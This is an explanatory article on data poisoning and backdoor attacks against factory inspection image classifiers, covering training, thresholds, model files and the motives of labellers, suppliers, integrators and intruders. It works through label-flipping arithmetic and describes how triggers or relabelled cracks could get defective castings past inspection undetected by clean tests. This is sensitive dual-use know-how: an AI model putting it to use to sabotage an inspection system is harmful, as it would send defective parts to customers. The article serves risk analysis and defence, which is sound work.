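# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on image classifiers, and the risk to inspection models that run on a local computer

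## How an inspection model is trained, installed and used

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. In factory inspection, a camera photographs each part on the line, and the classifier passes the part as good or marks it as defective. It does this with a model, a neural network that learns from thousands of example images instead of following hand-written rules. Anyone who can tamper with those examples or with the finished model can change its output. In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training images or their labels so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden response that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, an object or a lighting effect. The model behaves normally on all other images.

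Both attacks work through ordinary steps in making a model, illustrated here with a program that inspects metal castings. Its makers have 10,000 training images. Of these, 500 show defective castings, with 100 images for each of five defect types, including hairline cracks. The makers keep a separate test set out of training and use it to measure the finished model.

| | Castings | Good | Defective | Of these, hairline cracks |
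|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 100 |
| Test set | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 20 |
| One day's production | 10,000 | 9,950 | 50 | 10 |

Defective castings are ten times as common in the two image sets as on the production line. A test set with the line's proportions would contain ten defective castings, two of them with hairline cracks, which is too few to reliably measure how often the model misses a defect.

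### The network and its training

For each image, a classifier returns a confidence for every class. *Classification*, a chapter in the manual for the German company MVTec's HALCON vision library, gives the example of an image of a piece of fruit that gets 0.85 for apple, 0.12 for orange and 0.03 for lemon. The castings program needs only two classes, good and defective.

The network computes these confidences in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Numbers called weights, often millions of them, determine the transformations. The first layers respond to edges and curves and the later ones to more complex features, according to MVTec's *Deep Learning*. No single weight stands for "hairline crack", so an engineer cannot tell which castings a trained network will pass just by reading its weights.

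Training sets the weights. It needs labelled images and a loss function, which compares the network's confidences with the label and penalises the difference. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the labelled class. If a cracked casting has the label "defective" and the network gives that class 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if the network gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training looks for weights *w* that make the average over all *N* training images small:

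L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and p_w is the confidence that a network with weights *w* gives to that label. For each batch of images, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. A full pass over the training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs. With 100 images to a batch, an epoch over the castings takes 100 updates, and each batch contains one hairline crack on average.

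The formula does not test whether a label is true, so training uses a wrong label in the same way as a correct one. If a cracked casting is labelled "good", training adjusts the weights in a direction that makes the model more likely to pass cracked castings.

Few factories train a model from random weights, because that takes far more images and computing time than they have. They start with a pretrained model, a network already trained on other images, and continue training it on images of their own. This is called fine-tuning, or transfer learning in MVTec's terms. It works because edges and curves matter in almost any picture, so the weights of the early layers need little change. The networks that come with HALCON were trained on hundreds of thousands of images, according to MVTec's *From data acquisition to inference*, and the library also accepts networks from other suppliers. Either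 way, much of what the castings model has learned comes from images that the factory has never seen.

During training, engineers regularly test the model on a validation set, a separate group of images that are not used to update the weights. If results keep improving on the training images but get worse on the validation images, the network is overfitting, which means it is memorising examples and will do badly on new ones. Engineers also use the validation results to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, so MVTec recommends a separate test set for the final measurement.

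### The threshold, and what each error costs

The inspection program turns the model's confidence into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, which the factory can change without changing the weights. In software from Cognex, a large American maker of vision systems, scores below the threshold count as good and scores above it as bad. Cognex's *Standard Type Red Analyze Parameters* also describes setting a different threshold for each defect type. Some products add a band around the main threshold, and Zebra's *Understanding Thresholds* states that parts within this band should go through another inspection.

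The threshold sets the balance between missed defects and false rejects. A missed defect is a defective part that the model passes as good, and a false reject is a good part that it marks as defective. If the program requires stronger evidence to reject a casting, it will produce fewer false rejects but more missed defects.

Overall accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, hides this trade-off almost completely. A model that passes every casting classifies about 1,900 of the 2,000 test images correctly and scores 95%. On the line it would score 99.5%, but all 50 defective castings would be shipped every day. A more plausible failure is harder to notice. A model that classifies everything correctly except hairline cracks, which it always passes, scores 99% on the test set and 99.9% on the line, but lets through ten cracked castings a day.

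Two other helpful measures are recall, the share of defective parts that the model catches, and precision, the share of its rejects that are defective. The model that passes everything has a recall of zero. The model that misses every hairline crack has a recall of 80%, which might look like mediocre performance on all defects until someone counts each type separately and finds that it caught 0 of 20 cracks. Twenty cracks is also a small sample, so a model that catches all of them could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be missing up to about 14% of such cracks in production.

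The two errors also differ in price. A false reject costs a second look, or at worst a sound casting that goes back into the furnace. A missed defect reaches a customer and may end in a recall or a part that fails in use. Put the first at $5 and the second at $1,000, both invented figures, and compare two settings of the same model:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects in the test set (of 100) | 10 | 2 |
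| False rejects in the test set (of 1,900) | 4 | 38 |
| Test accuracy | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| F1 score on the test set | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Missed defects per day | 5 | 1 |
| False rejects per day | 21 | 199 |
| Cost per day | $5,105 | $1,995 |

The low threshold costs less than half as much, but it has lower accuracy and a lower F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The automatic setting in Cognex's software chooses the threshold that maximises F1, which does not account for the cost of errors. However, 199 of the 248 castings rejected each day at the low threshold are good, and staff who keep finding sound castings in the reject bin will be tempted to raise the threshold again.

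### Training on good parts only

Examples of defects are scarce in any well-run plant. Filling the training set would take every defective part the castings line produces in ten days, and someone would have to find and sort them all. *Deep learning tools improve inspection of terminal spot welding*, an article in the trade magazine Vision Systems Design, calls this one of the biggest hurdles in the field.

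Anomaly detectors are inspection models that learn mainly from good parts and flag whatever looks different, so they avoid much of the problem. For the castings, a detector would train on the 9,500 good images and leave the 500 defective ones for testing. Cognex's *Red Analyze Focused Unsupervised* explains that the company's software, in its good-parts-only mode, ignores any training image labeled "Bad", though such images remain useful for testing. The detector therefore depends on the "good" labels being correct. If an image of a cracked casting is mislabeled "good", it becomes part of what the detector treats as normal.

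An anomaly detector's output also differs from a classifier's. HALCON's detector scores each pixel by how likely it is to be abnormal, and derives a score for the whole image from these. MVTec's *Anomaly Detection and Global Context Anomaly Detection* states that the model itself does not classify anything; the user has to supply a threshold. MathWorks' *Getting Started with Anomaly Detection Using Deep Learning* describes a similar procedure, with separate calibration images for setting the threshold. Other settings can matter just as much for small defects such as hairline cracks. Cognex's tool has a parameter for the expected size of a feature, and Cognex warns that the tool will probably overlook defects smaller than this value.

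### From the camera to the inspection computer

First, a camera on the production line collects images under the same lighting and in the same positions as when the model will be used. MVTec advises against choosing only perfect images, because the model may then perform poorly on ordinary ones.

Next, people label the images. For a classifier, this can be as simple as sorting or naming files. HALCON, for example, can take an image's label from its folder name or file name. MVTec's *Developing industrial deep learning models* presents a labelling and training tool that requires no programming, so line operators, who know the castings best, can do the work themselves. Operators also disagree, get tired and make mistakes, so software makers have added review aids. The Label Check function described in Cognex's *Release Notes* scores the quality of each label so that reviewers can start with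 the most doubtful ones.

An engineer then trains the model, usually on a workstation with a graphics processor, reviews its errors, corrects labels and trains again. Two runs on the same folder can produce different weights. Cognex's software, for example, randomly selects a new set of training images each time.

The finished model must be saved as a model file, which contains the network's structure and weights, so that the inspection software can load it. ONNX is an open format for exchanging models between programs. According to mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*, an ONNX file contains a graph of operations and "initializers", which are the model's weights. Intel's OpenVINO toolkit stores the same content in two files, an .xml file that describes the layers in readable text and a .bin file that contains the weights. In an OpenVINO example, the text entry for one layer refers to 6,912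 bytes in the .bin file, enough for 1,728 weights of four bytes each. Anyone can read the layer's dimensions in the .xml file, but the weights are just a list of numbers.

Many installations also quantise the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. Using 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, cuts the space for the weights to about a quarter and speeds up the calculation on modest hardware. Quantisation needs no retraining, according to OpenVINO's *Post-training Quantization*, but the converter needs a small calibration set to estimate the range of values that pass through the network. The default in OpenVINO's *Basic Quantization Flow* is 300 images. According to MVTec's *optimize_dl_model_for_inference*, 10 to 20 images per class are enough for most applications. For castings, that would mean two to four images of each defect type if the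 engineer spreads them evenly.

Quantisation can reduce accuracy, and Cognex warns that the loss depends on the data. The model on the inspection computer is numerically different from the one the engineer trained, so it needs its own test. OpenVINO offers a procedure that keeps the loss within a chosen limit. Even a limit of one percentage point amounts to 20 images in the castings test set, so the quantised model could miss every hairline crack and still meet the limit.

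Installing a model mostly means copying it. Cognex's users export a "runtime workspace", which holds the trained tools without any images, and load it into the program that runs the camera. Cognex's *Runtime* recommends this arrangement where operators don't need to retrain, because it freezes the tools' parameters, and where several lines share the same settings. Anyone who later checks the model on the inspection computer will therefore find the weights but none of the images used to train them. A fault in one file also reaches every line that loads it. Copies can spread quickly, and in May 2026 Cognex announced that many users of its OneVision platform were going from a single line to several sites in days.

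Once installed, the model can work offline. An ordinary Windows or Linux computer, with or without a graphics processor, can run it on new images, a step called inference. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of models that are trained elsewhere, compressed and then run without a cloud service. It lists faster responses and greater privacy among the benefits, and more maintenance among the drawbacks. It also argues that local inference reduces exposure to attacks over the network and narrows the attack surface to the device itself. That is true of the running program, but the training images, the pretrained network or the model file could have been tampered with before the model was installed.

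### Retraining on site

An installed model needs further training when the pictures change, for example because the foundry introduces a new casting or someone replaces a lamp. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (2026) argues that inspection networks will have to adapt continuously because components vary, often on weak hardware. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new images loses what it learned from old ones. One remedy is to mix a small selection of the old images into the new training data.

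Ordinary retraining in HALCON uses the old and new images together. MVTec's *Continual Learning* describes an alternative, available since version 25.11, in which the user extends an existing classifier with new images alone and can do so directly on the device at the line. According to Vision Systems Design's *MVTec Updates HALCON Software*, five to ten images and a standard processor are enough. This is convenient for a plant whose training images are stored on a workstation elsewhere or with a supplier. However, a single wrongly labelled image of a casting counts for more in such an update, because it makes up between a tenth and a fifth of the images used, compared with one ten-thousandth of the original training set.

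## How the two attacks differ, and who could carry them out

In everyday use, poisoning and backdoors are separate threats. When Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations which attack on their AI systems would hurt them most, "poisoning" and "backdoored ML" were two different answers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draw the lines elsewhere. They use "poisoning" for every attack on a model during training, and distinguish four kinds:

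- Availability poisoning makes the model worse on all kinds of images, until nobody can use it.
- Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few images or for one group of images.
- Backdoor poisoning makes the model give the attacker's answer when an image contains the trigger.
- Model poisoning changes the model itself instead of its training data.

Three of these terms describe the result an attacker wants, while "model poisoning" describes what the attacker changes, so one attack can fall under two of them. For example, an engineer who edits the weights of the castings model so that it passes every casting with a blue dot has planted a backdoor without changing any training images. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the network's structure or the training code. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, therefore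 sort backdoor attacks by whether the attacker works through the training data, the model or the running system.

Poisoning also works without a trigger. If a labeller marks every hairline crack as good, the model learns to pass hairline cracks, with or without a blue dot. The term "triggerless backdoor" blurs the distinction between the two attacks. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses it for attacks on a small group of ordinary images, which NIST calls targeted poisoning.

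Data poisoning is a way to attack a model through its training data. A backdoor is a vulnerability planted in the model, and planting one through the training data is called backdoor poisoning.

### What each attacker wants

Let f(x) be the class that the finished model gives to an image x, and let y be the correct class. For any set S of ordinary images, the model's error is the share that it gets wrong:

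Err(S) = (number of images in S with f(x) ≠ y) / (number of images in S)

With t for the target class and T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, the attackers' aims are:

- **Availability poisoning:** Err(all images) is large.
- **Poisoning aimed at a group G:** Err(G) is large, and Err(all other images) stays small.
- **Poisoning aimed at one image x\*:** f(x\*) = t.
- **Backdoor:** Err(all images) stays small, and f(T(x)) = t for almost every image x.

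On the castings test set of 2,000 images, an availability attack might cause 400 errors, and nobody would install a model that is wrong 20% of the time. A completely successful attack on hairline cracks makes the model misclassify all 20 images that show them (Err(G) = 20/20), but raises the overall error by only one percentage point. Misclassifying a single image adds 0.05 points. A well-made backdoor adds almost nothing because no test image contains the trigger.

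The attack success rate of a backdoor should be measured only on the 100 defective castings in the test set. If someone adds the trigger to all 2,000 test images and counts how many the model calls "good", even a perfect model without a backdoor scores 95%, because 1,900 of the castings are good.

An anomaly detector passes an image x as normal when its score s(x) is below a threshold θ. An attacker with a backdoor therefore wants s(T(x)) < θ for defective parts, where T(x) is the image with the trigger added. *BadSAD* (2024) describes such an attack and presents it as the first known backdoor attack on an image anomaly detector, although researchers had been attacking classifiers this way since 2017.

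Poisoning aimed at one image is poorly suited to attacking an inspection model. The attacker has to know the image in advance, but the line photographs each casting long after training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that attacks designed for specific images are not expected to work on other images, even of the same class. For a factory, an attack on a whole group of images, such as those showing one defect type, matters far more.

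All attacks through the data share one difficulty, which is that the attacker does not choose the weights. If D is the clean part of the training set and P is the part the attacker controls, the availability attacker's problem is:

choose P so that Err(all images) is as large as possible for the model f_w, where w minimises L(w) over D ∪ P

L is the training loss, and the factory's own training program minimises it. To solve this properly, an attacker must predict how training will respond to each change in P, which takes a lot of computation and a good idea of the network and the data. Attackers who use wrong labels or simple triggers don't need this calculation. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, simple triggers may be less effective and easier to detect than optimised changes.

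### The attacks side by side

The table includes adversarial examples, which people often confuse with backdoors.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Knowledge needed | Must the attacker act again at inspection? | Who is harmed | Can a test on clean images show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Many training images or labels | Little for wrong labels; the data and the network for optimised images | No | The factory, through scrap, stoppages and complaints | Yes |
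| Poisoning aimed at a group | Images or labels of that group | Which images belong to the group | No | Customers who receive the defective parts, then the factory | Only if the test counts that group separately |
| Poisoning aimed at one image | A few training images, often with correct labels | The exact image, and the network or a similar one | No, but that image has to turn up | Whoever receives that part | Almost never |
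| Backdoor poisoning | Some training images, and usually their labels | Some of the training data | Yes, by showing the trigger | Customers who receive marked parts | No |
| Direct change to the model | Weights, network structure or training code | The model file or the training program | Yes for a backdoor, no for plain sabotage | The same people as in the matching data attack | Not a backdoor; plain sabotage, often |
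| Adversarial example | Only the part or image under inspection | The weights, many trial answers or a similar model | Yes, for every part | Customers who receive the altered parts | No, because the model is intact |

The answers about clean tests assume that the test labels are correct. If the person who mislabelled the training images also labelled the test images, the test labels can contain the same mistake the model learned, and the score will look excellent.

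Running the model on a local computer makes it easier for an attacker to learn how it works. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system and black-box if the attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. A cloud service can keep the model's weights on its own servers, but anyone who can copy the model file from an inspection computer can study the weights for as long as they like.

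Backdoors differ from ordinary data poisoning mainly in that the attacker must act twice. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark comparison of these attacks, describes an attacker who changes data during training and then inserts the trigger when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though they add that an attacker can also plant one through the source code. The second step is extra work, but it lets the attacker choose which parts pass inspection. If the trigger is a blue sticker, for example, the attacker can put it on specific cracked castings, a choice they wouldn't have if they had only poisoned the model to miss hairline cracks.

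### Adversarial examples leave the model alone

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. Given an image x and a model f, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights. The change exploits a weakness that the model picked up in normal training. NIST calls this evasion.

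On an inspection line, an adversarial example and a backdoor trigger could look alike, since either could be a sticker on a casting. Adversarial changes to real objects have made models classify stop signs as speed limit signs, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger first and gets the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be something plain that occurs in any factory, such as a chalk mark. An attacker who uses adversarial examples instead has to find a pattern that already works on the model, by calculating with the weights, submitting many trial images or experimenting on a similar model.

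The two attacks also require different defenses. Retraining from clean data and a clean starting network removes a backdoor, but the new model will still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Checking the training data will not reveal an adversarial example, because the attack does not change that data.

### People near the inspection line

**Labellers** can usually change labels but not images. That is enough for availability poisoning or for an attack on one group, such as hairline cracks. Relabelling all 100 hairline cracks changes only 1% of the castings training set. If some defective castings already carry a distinctive mark, a labeller could also create a backdoor by labelling them all as good.

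This role is also the only one for which there is a reported case with a motive. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and one described staff at a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. People who want to keep their jobs benefit from a failure visible enough to make the company give up on the model, not from a subtle gap in crack detection. A clean test is best at finding attacks that cause such visible failures.

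**Operators** who earn a throughput bonus lose money whenever the model rejects a casting. They can make the model more lenient by labelling doubtful castings "good" when the system asks for new examples. In a small on-site update, even one such label can affect the model. The operator needs no knowledge of machine learning and may not even think of it as cheating. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these systems on data from the running plant, and an attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during that period can teach the detector to treat them as normal.

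**Parts suppliers** are well placed to use a backdoor because they handle the parts before the camera photographs them. Suppose a car maker uses the castings program to check deliveries from a foundry. If, for illustration, the foundry receives $20 for each casting that passes and 50 are rejected each day, it loses $1,000 a day, or $250,000 over 250 working days. A mark that makes the model pass the rejected castings would recover that money, at least until the castings start to fail in use.

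But the foundry has to get the backdoor into the model first. It might pay someone who works on the model, or it might send marked sample castings for the training set. If it sends samples, the car maker's staff would assign the labels, so the foundry would need a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images have labels that look correct to a human. The foundry also has to know which castings are bad, because if it marks every casting, marked castings will soon appear in the car maker's test images, and a test on them would show that the model passes them all. The scheme works best for a foundry that knows a particular batch is defective and wants to ship it anyway.

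**Integrators**, the firms that build and install inspection systems, can often change everything in the table. They may collect the images, train the network, write the program and deliver the model file. They don't have to show the client the data they actually used. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* makes this point about outsourced training in general.

In *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026) describe a fictional company that hires an outside team to build a mushroom detector with an agreed target accuracy. The team's lead developer trains the model to identify a deadly species as an edible one when the mushroom carries a coloured circle. The manager tests the model only on clean images and approves it because it meets the target. In the story, the first victim dies eight months later. The researchers built and tested the model,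 but they say little about the attacker's motive ("financial, political, or purely evil"). An integration firm that was caught would lose its customers, so a single employee, perhaps one paid by a supplier, is a more plausible attacker than the firm.

**Publishers of pretrained models** can reach the most companies but have the least control over an attack. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of 271 practitioners fine-tuned models from third parties, so one compromised model could affect many companies. However, the publisher does not know who will use the model or for what, and the model's original classes will not include "good casting". The publisher would also need someone to put the trigger in front of the camera. It could gain from indiscriminate damage or from selling a backdoor to others, but it is hard to see how it would profit directly from one factory's castings.

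**Intruders** on the inspection computer can replace the model file. An intruder who wants to hurt the factory only needs a model that misses hairline cracks, with no trigger required. For example, if each missed defect cost $1,000, missing ten cracked castings a day would cost the factory $10,000 a day. A backdoor would suit this intruder poorly because it does nothing until someone marks a casting, and each visit to the line is another chance to be caught.

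When several plants train a model together, a dishonest partner could also attack it. A single factory with its own model does not face this risk. In federated learning, each plant trains on its own images and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server. Liu and Lv (2026) tested targeted poisoning of industrial image classifiers in this arrangement. They report a far higher attack success rate than earlier methods achieved, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. A drop near the top of that range would be easy to see in a test on clean images.

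### How often outsiders have the necessary access

Papers on these attacks tend to assume that the attacker can alter a lot of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared practitioners' answers with a survey of the research. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%, and the other 12 assumed less than 10%. For the castings, 10% to 30% would be 1,000 to 3,000 training images.

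Among respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not reach the training data at all, and 6.6% said that it was open to third parties. Backdoor poisoning needs access to both the training data and the input of the running model, which only 4.7% gave to third parties. The paper concludes that all the attacks it studied are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access.

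These figures underestimate the risk for an inspection line in two ways. They cover only outsiders' access, whereas labellers, operators and integrators have access as part of their jobs. They also count only direct access. Some companies that kept their training data closed had collected part of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it. This matters less for a factory that photographs its own parts, although the pretrained network it starts from could have been trained on altered public data.

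Small updates also weaken the objection that poisoning requires altering too many images. To alter 20% of the images, an attacker would have to change 2,000 in a set of 10,000, which is a lot of work and easy to notice, but only one in a five-image update.

### Surveys of attacks and fears

Practitioners have worried about poisoning for years. Of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed, ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, four named backdoored models and two named adversarial examples. The sample included cybersecurity firms, banks and one food processor, but no maker of industrial parts. The organisations described what they feared rather than what they had experienced, and the interviewers suspected that the famous case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had influenced their answers. One security analyst was more concerned about phishing and ordinary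 malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of the 139 participants said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described something the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion and two were poisoning. One poisoning case was the sabotage by labellers, and the other was a vague remark about systems retrained to give false outputs. Two cases among 139 participants, about 1.4%, are too few for a reliable estimate of how common poisoning is.

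Participants who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. Others doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to try. One participant described a malware detector that got worse after retraining because a single family of malware dominated the new data. The cause was a badly configured filter, but an attack would have looked the same from the outside.

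A newer survey, *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), gives a much higher figure. It reports that 26% of 3,001 security staff in Britain and the United States had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous year. This is weak evidence. The company behind the survey sells compliance software, and the report links the attacks to language models that companies build for themselves. In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had been fined over data protection within a year, which is hard to believe and casts doubt on the other answers.

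### No documented attack on an inspection line

None of the surveys, incident lists or research papers discussed here documents a real poisoning or backdoor attack on a factory inspection model. Vassilev and colleagues list three real-world cases of poisoning, none involving images. Users taught the chatbot Tay to post offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to weaken its spam filter. Someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which caused the ransomware to be misclassified. All three systems kept learning from material that strangers sent in. An inspection model that learns on site is similarly exposed only if an attacker can add to its training data.

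*Wild Patterns Reloaded* mentions the nearest case with pictures, in which extremists uploaded photographs of portable ovens on wheels with the label "Jewish baby strollers", and Google's image search then displayed them for that phrase. This attack with wrong labels worked, but its target was a public search engine. The evidence from manufacturing comes from the laboratory. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), for example, found that wrong labels could seriously damage a steel inspection model. This shows that the attack can work on such images, but it is not evidence that anyone has tried it in a plant.

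The lack of cases is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compare nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with counts updated to July 2026. The largest has more than 16,600 entries, so one of them could include a relevant case. But few cover AI security, and most depend on published media reports instead of reports from the companies affected. Only one, with 32 entries, draws on anonymous reports. Much of the collections' recent growth also comes from technology other than image classifiers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that language models and AI agents account for a large share of recorded incidents.

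The poisoning of an inspection model is especially unlikely to be recorded. The visible result would be a cracked casting that passed inspection, which also happens every day with models that haven't been poisoned. To recognise an attack, someone has to suspect one, keep the old training data and compare it with the original parts. Even then, the company has little reason to tell its customers.

### Would an attacker choose something simpler?

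A sceptic would say that attackers will prefer cheap, familiar methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. A foundry that wants bad castings to pass can bribe the worker who handles the rejects, fill the cracks or forge a test certificate. A saboteur can cut a cable.

Published research gives some support to those who doubt the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from a collection kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It finds that academics staged some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network security, repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of any real intruder using gradients to evade detection. *When Your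 AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collects 32 AI security incidents and traces many of them to neglect of ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

The point about gradients, however, concerns a technically demanding form of evasion, and poisoning can be much simpler. Changing a label takes one click, which is all the labellers in the 2022 survey needed to do. Bribery can also be part of a poisoning attack, since paying a labeller or a developer is probably the easiest way for a supplier to gain access to the training data.

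Bribing a developer to plant a backdoor can benefit a supplier for longer than bribing a worker on the line. The worker has to cooperate on every shift and may ask for more money, while the model passes marked castings on every shift and on every line that loads the same file, even after the developer has left. If the model has replaced the human inspector, there may also be nobody at the line to bribe. Poisoning is also easier for a saboteur to explain away than a cut cable, because missed hairline cracks look like a sign that the model needs more training images.

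The strength of this reply depends on the attacker. It is convincing for labellers and operators, whose attacks cost almost nothing. A supplier has to pay for access and technical work before the first bad casting gets through, so a backdoor makes sense only if the scheme will run for months. For a single bad batch, a forged certificate is cheaper. The reply is weakest for an intruder who already controls the inspection computer. That person can usually raise the decision threshold in a few seconds, without training data or a new model, and would bother to replace the model file only if somebody at the factory checks the threshold.

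## Poisoning with wrong labels

Label flipping is the simplest form of data poisoning. The attacker gives a training image the wrong label without changing the image itself. In the castings project, a labeller could mark a cracked casting as good, and every epoch of training would then push the model towards passing it. Because hairline cracks look alike, the wrong label also makes the model more likely to pass other cracked castings, including ones the foundry has not made yet.

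According to NIST (2025), an attacker may need to flip a large share of the labels to reduce a model's overall performance, but flipping labels works well against a few chosen targets.

### The effect on an ideal classifier

Let p(x) be the true probability that a casting with image x is defective. For a clear picture of a deep crack it is almost 1. For a faint line that could be a crack or a harmless scratch, it might be 0.6. Now suppose an attacker picks a share r of the defective images at random and relabels them as good. Among castings that look like x, a share p(x) are defective, and only 1 − r of those keep their correct label. The share labelled "defective" is therefore

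p̃(x) = (1 − r) · p(x)

An ideal classifier, with unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern, learns exactly this number. If it gives "defective" a confidence of q for such images, its average loss on them is −p̃ ln q − (1 − p̃) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p̃. The inspection program rejects a casting when this confidence exceeds the threshold θ, so it now rejects only castings with

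p(x) > θ / (1 − r)

With a threshold of 1/2, the true probability has to exceed 1/(2(1 − r)).

| Share of defective images relabelled "good" | True probability needed for rejection, threshold 0.5 | The same, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | no casting is rejected | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | no casting is rejected | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | no casting is rejected | no casting is rejected |

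As r rises, the model starts passing doubtful castings before obviously defective ones. At r = 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, it still rejects every obvious defect but passes the casting with the faint line, whose learned probability has dropped from 0.6 to 0.42. At r = 0.5, even the worst casting's probability no longer exceeds the threshold.

A low threshold, which a factory might choose anyway because missed defects are expensive, makes the attack much harder. So does giving defective images more weight in training, which is common when they are rare. Counting each defective casting 19 times, to balance 500 defective images against 9,500 good ones, has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. The attacker then has to relabel about 95% of the defects. However, factories often use labelled images to choose the threshold. If the attacker labelled those too, every crack that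 the attacker marked "good" and the model correctly rejects will count as a false reject, which gives the engineer a reason to raise the threshold.

### Sixty cracks

An attacker who cares about only one kind of defect can relabel images of that kind alone. Suppose a labeller relabels 60 of the 100 hairline cracks in the castings training set as non-defective. This changes only 0.6% of the 10,000 labels, but r is 0.6 for hairline cracks. The ideal classifier therefore gives a confidence of only 0.4 that they are defective, and passes all of them at a threshold of 0.5.

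The two groups of labels balance at a confidence of 0.4. Each crack labelled "good" pulls the confidence q down with a strength proportional to q, and each crack labelled "defective" pulls it up with a strength proportional to 1 − q. With 60 cracks labelled "good" and 40 labelled "defective", the pulls are equal when 60q = 40(1 − q), so q = 0.4.

If the labeller had spread the same 60 changes evenly over all 500 defective images, r would be 0.12 for each defect type. The model would reject castings with a true probability of being defective above 0.57 instead of 0.50, and hardly anyone would notice a difference on the line.

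The attack that targets only hairline cracks lowers test accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the labeller has also marked 12 of the 20 cracks in the test set as good, a model that passes all 20 appears correct on those 12, and the measured loss falls to 0.4 points.

### Where real networks depart from the ideal

A real network is trained on only 100 hairline cracks and has enough weights to memorise each of their labels. If training goes on long enough, its confidence for those cracks may end up near 0 or 1 instead of 0.4. A new crack then tends to get the label of the training crack it most resembles. The share of new cracks that the network misses therefore rises gradually with r instead of jumping at r = 0.5. It misses roughly 30% at r = 0.3, where the ideal classifier would still catch all the clear ones, and roughly 60% at r = 0.6, where the ideal classifier would miss them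 all. Stopping training early brings the network closer to the ideal classifier, because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Wrong labels can make a simple model less accurate even when they would not affect an ideal classifier. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped labels at random in two standard sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each set has ten classes, and they trained on 8,000 images from each set. With 20% of the labels (1,600) wrong, about 80% of the images of a 3 still carry the label "3" and only about 2% carry each of the other labels, so an ideal classifier would still learn the correct label. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, fell from 90.1% to 83.0% accuracy on the digits. A random forest, which lets many decision trees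 vote, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The study did not test neural networks, so its results give little indication of how much accuracy an inspection model would lose.

### Attacks on one subpopulation

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) use the term "subpopulation attack" for poisoning aimed at one group of similar images, such as images of hairline cracks. In their experiments, the attacker does not know the victim's training images or weights but has a separate collection of similar images. The attacker trains a network on that collection, uses its last layer to sort the images into 100 groups by similarity, and then adds wrongly labelled images from one group to the victim's training set.

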